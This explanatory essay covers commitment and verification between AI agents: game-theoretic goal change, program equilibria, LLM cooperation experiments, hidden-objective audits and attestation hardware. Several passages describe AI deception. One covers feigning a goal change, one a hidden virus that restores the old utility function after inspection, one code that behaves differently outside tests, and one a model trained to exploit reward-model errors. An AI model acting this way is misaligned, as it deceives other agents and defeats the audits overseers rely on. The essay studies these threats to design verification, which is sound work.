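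An earlier version of the paper, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2003), applies the theory to overconfidence in a family of games that includes this one. If Bill visibly overestimates the return on each unit of effort by 0.5, he puts in about 4.27 units and Rose 3.93. His real payoff rises to 16.07, while hers falls to 15.47. If the more successful types spread, everyone eventually overestimates the return by about 0.53 and gets only 15.51. They would all have done better without the bias, and they could have got 16.67 each by agreeing to fish less.

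The same bias is beneficial when one person's effort helps the other. If each unit of Rose's effort raises the return on Bill's effort by half a unit instead of lowering it, and vice versa, ordinary players each get 44.4. Overconfidence again spreads, but now everyone's extra work helps the others, and each player gets 46.3. So whether a visible change helps or harms other people depends on the game as well as on the taste.

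Overconfidence also persists in this model when players don't always see each other's preferences. If they see them in only half of their meetings, the long-run bias in the fishing example falls from about 0.53 to 0.26. The bias disappears only if players never see each other's preferences. Heifetz and colleagues also let players pretend to be more overconfident than they are, which lowers their payoff by an amount that grows with the square of the exaggeration. If exaggerating by one unit lowers the payoff by 1, the fishers settle at a real bias of 0.42 and display a bias of 0.53.

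The theorem does not cover games with only a few possible actions. In the running example, a slight change does nothing, since defecting still dominates if Bill lowers the value of betrayal from 6 to 5.9. But visible changes can also hurt others in games without a continuous range of actions. In an example from Miller and colleagues, two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. If one of them visibly comes to intensely dislike receiving less than $80, the other will probably accept $20, but if both do, they get nothing.

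The next table gives an agent's payoff in dollars if two ordinary agents split the money equally. It also includes agents who refuse anything less than half:

| Own taste | Partner: ordinary | Partner: refuses less than $80 | Partner: refuses less than $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary** | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| **Refuses less than $80** | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| **Refuses less than $50** | 50 | 0 | 50 |

In *Solving the Prisoners' Dilemma*, Panchekha suspects that nobody can gain by changing their own values in a way that hurts others. He reasons that the other agent can always keep its original values, and that nobody can do better against those values than by keeping their own. The second claim fails here, because an agent facing an ordinary partner raises its share from $50 to $80 by adopting the aversion, and the partner loses $30.

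The example also shows that moral agents cannot always achieve the best result for the group, which answers a question from *Moral Prisoners*. If the only available tastes are the ordinary one and the refusal to accept less than $80, then in one equilibrium each agent adopts the refusal with probability 60 per cent. As a result, 36 per cent of meetings end with no agreement, and agents average $32 each instead of the $50 they would get if none of them could change tastes. They are still moral in Panchekha's sense, since each has chosen a taste that serves its original utility function as well as any other.

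Refusing less than half offers some protection. If everybody visibly has this preference, an agent that holds out for $80 gets nothing. The people who turn down $20 in Aumann's ultimatum game may be following a similar rule. But while nobody is holding out for $80, agents who insist on half earn no more than ordinary agents, so their share of the population can shrink. If it falls below 37.5 per cent and the rest are ordinary, holding out for $80 earns more than $50 on average and becomes worthwhile again.

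## How an AI agent could show that its goal has changed

People have little control over what they want and cannot let others read it. An AI agent is software, so it might be able to edit its own utility function and show other agents the result. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, the computer scientist Omohundro (2009) expects advanced AI systems to protect their utility functions, because a system that wants to win chess games will win fewer of them if it stops wanting to. He describes an exception for conflicts, where a system might gain by coming to value retribution against anyone who harms it, even when retaliating leaves it worse off, and then revealing this to its opponent. He credits the point to the researcher Carl Shulman. In his 2008 paper on the same subject, which Miller and colleagues quote, Omohundro adds that the opponent has to believe what the agent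 reveals, and that this requirement "introduces additional complexities".

In the running example, suppose Rose moves first and can give up 1 of her own payoff after the game to reduce Bill's by 2. Under her original utility function she would only lose by doing this, so Bill can betray her without fear of it. If Bill can see that she now values revenge on a betrayer at more than 1, he expects betrayal to leave him with 4 instead of 6. He then does better by cooperating if she does, so Rose cooperates and both get 5.

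Rose never has to take revenge, so she would do just as well by pretending to want it, if Bill believed her. The incentive to pretend is even stronger for cooperativeness, because an agent that successfully pretends to have become cooperative gets 6 instead of 5. Miller and colleagues likewise conclude that an AI system would gain more by pretending to change its goal than by actually changing it.

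### Making a utility function readable

Miller and colleagues list three conditions that probably hold in most cases where an AI system wants to change its utility function. The system must expect the change to lead to better results as judged by its old function. It must care how other agents treat it, so a system much more powerful than everyone else would have no reason to change. Other agents must also be able to observe its utility function at least partly.

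Systems that meet these conditions have a reason to make themselves easier for others to understand. A system could keep the same values but rewrite the algorithm that computes them to make it clearer. It could also show others its code. Systems that want to keep the rest of their code secret could agree to let a program examine them and report only their utility functions.

A system's actions may also reveal its values. It can disguise what it wants by acting against it, but each time it does so it gives up some of what it wants. Miller and colleagues suggest that a system spread over great distances would find this disguise harder to maintain because its parts would have trouble coordinating. They also suggest that stronger agents could learn about a powerful system's values from how it has treated weaker neighbours. But a system that expects to meet stronger agents has a reason to treat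 its neighbours well whatever its values, just as a mimic has a reason to build up a good record.

A system could also make a real but temporary change. Before changing, it could hide a computer virus near its code that would later restore the old utility function. Anyone who inspected the utility function in the meantime would find a real change. Suppose Bill's change has probability r of reverting before he plays, and Rose trusts him because she overlooks this risk. He averages 5(1 − r) + 6r = 5 + r by his original utility function, so before changing he would want the virus to be as reliable as possible. He averages 5 − r by his changed function, so afterwards he would want to find the virus and remove it.

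Miller and colleagues therefore expect changed systems to spend resources searching themselves for such traps. This search and any doubt that others still have both make changing less worthwhile. If Rose has changed too and they move at the same time, she will cooperate only if she thinks the chance of reversion is at most one half.

Even without a virus, partners will trust an agent's change of goal less if the agent could easily change its goal again, as the system whose only goal was once paperclips could. Bill could reassure Rose by making his new utility function strongly penalise all further changes, but his original function gives him a reason to exempt changes that would serve the original function better.

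Once some agents can prove their honesty, the others come under suspicion. Miller and colleagues imagine a spell that everyone can recognise and that forces its caster to tell the truth. Someone who went into a business negotiation or a criminal trial without casting it would inspire less trust than if the spell did not exist.

The same thing can happen in the running example. Suppose 60 per cent of agents have changed and nobody can prove it. A changed Rose can still trust a stranger, since she needs only an even chance of cooperation. Now suppose three quarters of the changed agents find a free way to prove their change and use it. Out of every 100 agents, 45 now offer proof, while 15 changed agents and 40 unchanged ones do not. Only 27 per cent of the agents without proof have changed, so Rose defects against them. The 15 changed agents who cannot prove their change lose her trust, although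 they are no different from before.

### Goals, policies and running programs

Rose might verify Bill's utility function, his policy or the program that is running. A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation. The running program is the one that actually chooses the agent's action, which may not be the one its owner has shown to others.

| What Rose verifies | What she learns | What she still doesn't know |
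|---|---|---|
| **Utility function** | Bill values betraying a cooperator at 4 | Whether he expects her to cooperate, and whether he is good at getting what he wants |
| **Policy** | Bill's rule is to cooperate with cooperators | Whether he will actually follow this rule |
| **Running program** | The program she inspected will make the choice | What that program will do, unless she understands it |

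Panchekha's argument requires Rose to know Bill's utility function, because she uses it to predict what he will do. If she could verify his policy and know that he was bound to it, she would not need to know what he wanted.

### Programs that read each other

In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which players write programs to play for them, and each program can read the other's code before acting. Suppose Rose submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

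If Bill submits an exact copy of Rose's program, the two programs match, both cooperate, and he gets 5. If he submits any other program, Rose's program defects, so he gets 1 if his program defects and 0 if it cooperates. The exact copy is therefore his best choice, and the same reasoning applies to Rose. Tennenholtz called such a pair of programs a program equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium between the people who choose the programs. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* describes the same rule as an instruction that two players could give to their representatives.

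Neither player's utility function has to change. Bill would still prefer 6 to 5, but no program can get him 6 against Rose's, because any program that defects against her is different from hers. A change of taste makes Bill want to cooperate when he chooses. In Tennenholtz's game he does not choose then, because his program acts for him and he cannot replace it after Rose's program has read it.

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, since neither player gains by switching if the other's program always defects. But Bill loses nothing by submitting the identical-code rule in case Rose does the same, because he gets 1 either way if her program always defects.

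The rule's weakness is that the code must match exactly. If Bill writes the same rule with one extra space, both programs defect. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, therefore study programs that try to prove what the other will do. One of these is DUPOC, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". It searches every proof up to a certain length and cooperates only if one shows that the other program will cooperate with it. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, nobody can exploit DUPOC.

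Two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other if the length limit is high enough, even though each will cooperate only after proving that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. If a proof system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that the two programs cooperate. If there were a proof of it, each program would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that the programs cooperate.

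The same reasoning shows that two copies of CUPOD ("Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection") defect against each other, even though CUPOD seems more generous than DUPOC. CUPOD cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. If there were a proof that two copies of CUPOD defect against each other, both would find it and defect. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, so each copy gets 1, while two copies of DUPOC each get 5.

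CUPOD's choice also depends on the maximum length of the proofs it can consider. Critch and colleagues point out that with a limit of ten characters, it cooperates even with a program that always defects, because the proof of defection is longer than that. In the running example, it would get 0. With a limit of a billion characters, it would find the proof, defect and get 1.

Critch and colleagues left open what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settled the question for a specific proof system. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in DUPOC's code gives CUPOD, and vice versa. The same swap turns every valid proof into another valid proof of the same length, so the two programs must choose opposite actions. Since no opponent can exploit DUPOC, it must be the one that defects.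 In the running example, DUPOC gets 6 and CUPOD gets 0.

Duclaux and colleagues checked their results with about 159,000 lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. But the outcomes for some pairs of simple programs depend on an unsolved problem about how long certain proofs have to be. So someone who knows every line of two programs may still be unable to tell whether they will cooperate.

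Searching through all possible proofs also takes far too long in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code. The top three programs ignored this code and played at random.

Caspar Oesterheld proposed a simpler method in 2019. With a small probability, say 10 per cent, Bill's program cooperates unconditionally. Otherwise it simulates how Rose's program would treat it and copies the result. If Rose's program works in the same way, the simulation will contain another simulation, and so on. Eventually one of the simulated programs will cooperate unconditionally, and every program above it in the chain will then cooperate too. A program that always defects averages only 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5 against Bill's. Bill's program averages 0.9 against such a defector, which is 0.1 less than it would get by always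 defecting.

### When programs are only partly visible

All these programs work only if they can read the code that will actually run. Duclaux and colleagues prove that this kind of cooperation disappears if each player can always replace its program with another that acts differently but looks the same to the other player. Leaving random choices aside, the only equilibrium outcomes are then those of the original game, which in the running example means mutual defection. This is the earlier argument against hidden changes of utility, applied to programs.

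The theorem also limits what Rose can learn by testing Bill's program. If she sees only how it responds to a set of test cases, Bill can make it behave differently in every other case. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that testing can deter betrayal only if the program can't distinguish real situations from tests.

Duclaux and colleagues also simulated cases between these extremes. Eight programs played a prisoner's dilemma while receiving signals about which program they faced. The researchers measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the other program's identity that the signal removed. A program cooperated if, given the signal, its partner was likely enough to be one it would cooperate with under full transparency.

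If programs required a 50 per cent chance, full cooperation became possible at a transparency of 0.14 when signals reflected the programs' behaviour, and at 0.07 when they reflected how similar the code was. Raising the required chance to 80 per cent increased the threshold for behavioural signals to 0.48. Simulated populations always reached full cooperation at or above the threshold and never below it. Programs that required certainty cooperated only at full transparency.

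These thresholds are encouraging because quite poor signals were sometimes enough. But each program had a complete list of the possibilities it might face, and there were only eight. Outside the simulation, someone could write a new program designed to send a reassuring signal and then defect.

### Why a neural network is hard to read

Most advanced AI systems are neural networks, which have no written utility function. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the network behaves in ways that score well. No single weight represents the value of betraying a cooperator, so an engineer cannot simply lower that value from 6 to 4, and Rose cannot look it up. The score used in training is written down, but the trained network may pursue something else.

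An AI agent's policy is also hard for another agent to read. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains that giving one network another's weights as input would take an impractical amount of computing. The weights would also tell the network little, because very different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour. Tennenholtz's rule could still work between two agents with identical weights and instructions, but further training of either agent would make their weights differ.

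Lin and colleagues propose that agents write their policies as ordinary computer code, which language models can read and respond to. Others can then inspect the short program that plays on the model's behalf, even if the model's weights remain opaque.

### Experiments with language models

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, began by testing whether language models can understand such programs. They took 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from a software library and asked models whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time with comments and informative strategy names removed, and 84 per cent of the time with every name in the code replaced by a meaningless string.

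That is much better than people do at spotting a cooperator from a short video. But the library's strategies were not written to deceive a reader. A program could also pass this test and still defect later, or against a partner who had defected once.

In the main experiment, two agents based on the language model Kimi K2 each wrote a program to play ten rounds. They then saw the results and each other's code and wrote new programs, repeating this until each had written ten versions. The programs could also read each other's current code while they ran. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped.

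The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents, and they exploited the cooperative agents only moderately. When the researchers used the average payoffs to simulate evolution, populations of either cooperative or deceptive agents were stable in the prisoner's dilemma. In a more complex coin-collecting game, agents that simply maximised their payoff took over.

Readable code may not have caused this cooperation. The programs relied on reading each other's code most in the first version, and later versions relied more on what had happened in earlier games. The agents found that simple reciprocal strategies worked well in the prisoner's dilemma, and these can sustain cooperation over ten rounds without reading any code. The code also didn't show which instructions its author had received, and the author could replace it after every ten rounds.

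In Glass's tournament, players publish strategies in ordinary English instead of computer code, and a language model determines what each strategy implies. One player has 60 units of money and, after the model has read both strategies, either shares them equally or keeps everything. Additional money is worth less to a player who already has some, so a share is worth about five times as much to the player who receives it as to the player who gives it up, the same ratio as in the running example.

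Nine strategies played in both roles against every strategy, including themselves. The winner, with a score of 59.06, shared with exactly those that would share with it. A strategy that also refused to share with unconditional cooperators, somewhat like the preferences that Macintosh recommends, came second with 59.01. A strategy that always shared scored 48.08, and one that always kept the money came last with 40.43.

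When the winning strategy meets itself, its rule is circular and is consistent with both copies sharing or both refusing to share. The language model acting as judge chose sharing, without anything like Löb's theorem. Glass attributes this choice to the judge rather than the strategy, so a different judge might decide otherwise. Two other language models agreed with the original judge on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions, which suggests that they read the strategies in similar ways.

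In the tournament, the judge carries out each published strategy, so no player can publish one strategy and follow another. A real agent that published a generous document would still have to show that the document controlled its actions.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested arrangements that outsiders enforce. Six language models played four social dilemmas. When each game was played only once and without any of these arrangements, all the models always defected. The researchers then added repeated play, reputations, contracts for payments between players, or a mediator to whom players could delegate their decision.

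The mediator announces in advance what it will do. In the running example, it could promise to cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. Bill's payoffs would be:

| Bill's choice | Rose delegates | Rose defects herself | Rose cooperates herself |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| **Defect** | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| **Cooperate** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

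Delegating is never worse for Bill than the alternatives, and it is much better if Rose delegates too. He does not need to know what she wants, but he must be sure that the mediator will do what it announced.

Tewolde and colleagues found that contracts and mediators produced the most cooperation among capable models. Cooperation based on repeated play fell sharply when partners changed. Cooperation under these arrangements became more common in a simulated population where more successful models spread. The models justified most of their decisions at least partly by self-interest.

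These results show that language models can recognise when a commitment makes cooperation worthwhile. Like the bonds and payments discussed earlier, the commitments changed the models' circumstances. The results do not show that any model's goal changed, since the same models defected without such an arrangement.

The agents also have to agree on a commitment first. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) tests whether language-model agents can negotiate their own contracts, in forms ranging from ordinary language to code. In its bargaining tasks, the agents performed poorly when their positions were unequal. An enforcer can see from a contract what the agents agreed to, but not what they want.

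### Looking for a hidden goal

Some researchers try to discover a model's goal by examining the model itself. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal, which was to get high scores from the automated systems that grade models during training, even where those systems made mistakes. Four teams that had not been told the goal then investigated the model. The three teams that could examine its weights and training data found the goal. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and did not find it.

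This comes closer to checking a utility function than reading a program does. If audits were reliable, they could solve Rose's problem. Suppose an audit detects three quarters of unchanged agents and never wrongly flags a changed one. If half of all agents have changed, there is an 80 per cent chance that an agent that passes has changed, which is enough for Rose to cooperate. The detection rate is also well above one fifth, the rate at which changing becomes worthwhile for an agent.

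But four teams examining one model cannot establish how often audits succeed. The researchers knew when a team had found the aim because they had planted it, whereas in an ordinary audit nobody knows whether another aim remains undiscovered. The team that could only talk to the model failed, which suggests that Bill would have to hand over a lot of private information.

### Proving which program is running

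An audit helps Rose only if the model she deals with is the one the auditors examined. Bill could show them a changed model and then use an unchanged one. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes hardware that addresses this problem, called a trusted execution environment. This is a protected part of a computer that even the owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. It can produce a signed report containing a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the code or model inside. Rose can check the signature and compare the hash with that of the audited model.

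The method is fast enough for everyday use. According to Schlegel and Sun, the protection slows recent Nvidia chips by at most 7 per cent. To use Tennenholtz's identical-code rule, Bill and Rose would need little more than matching fingerprints.

The hardware could also run the evaluating program that Miller and colleagues imagine, which would take Bill's code as input and output only a statement about his utility function. Rose would know that the program was the one they had agreed on, but somebody would still have to write a program that could find a utility function in a neural network.

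Schlegel and Sun mainly consider agents that commit to forgetting something, with hardware ensuring that the information is deleted. An agent might use this to delete its old utility function, making it less likely to secretly return to it. However, the hardware could not show that the agent had not stored another copy elsewhere.

Rose also has to trust the hardware. Attackers have extracted secrets from protected environments by measuring how long operations take or by observing which parts of memory a program uses. Foreshadow, an attack that Jo Van Bulck and colleagues published in 2018, obtained keys that certain Intel chips used to sign their reports. Someone with such a key could forge a report that a program was running when it was not.

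Cryptographic proofs avoid this dependence on a chip's secrets. The model's owner publishes a commitment, a short piece of data that fixes the weights without revealing them. Each answer comes with a mathematical proof that those weights produced it from a given input. In *zkLLM* (2024), Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported that they could produce such a proof for a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. That might be fast enough for one important decision but would be too slow for an ordinary conversation.

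Both methods show which model produced an answer, but not what its goal is or how it will behave in other situations. They also do not guarantee that anyone will act on the answer. Bill could run the audited model, give Rose a valid proof that it had chosen to cooperate, and then keep his cap anyway. To prevent this, the model would have to control what Bill hands over. If he were paying Rose from an account, for example, the protected hardware could hold the only key to it.
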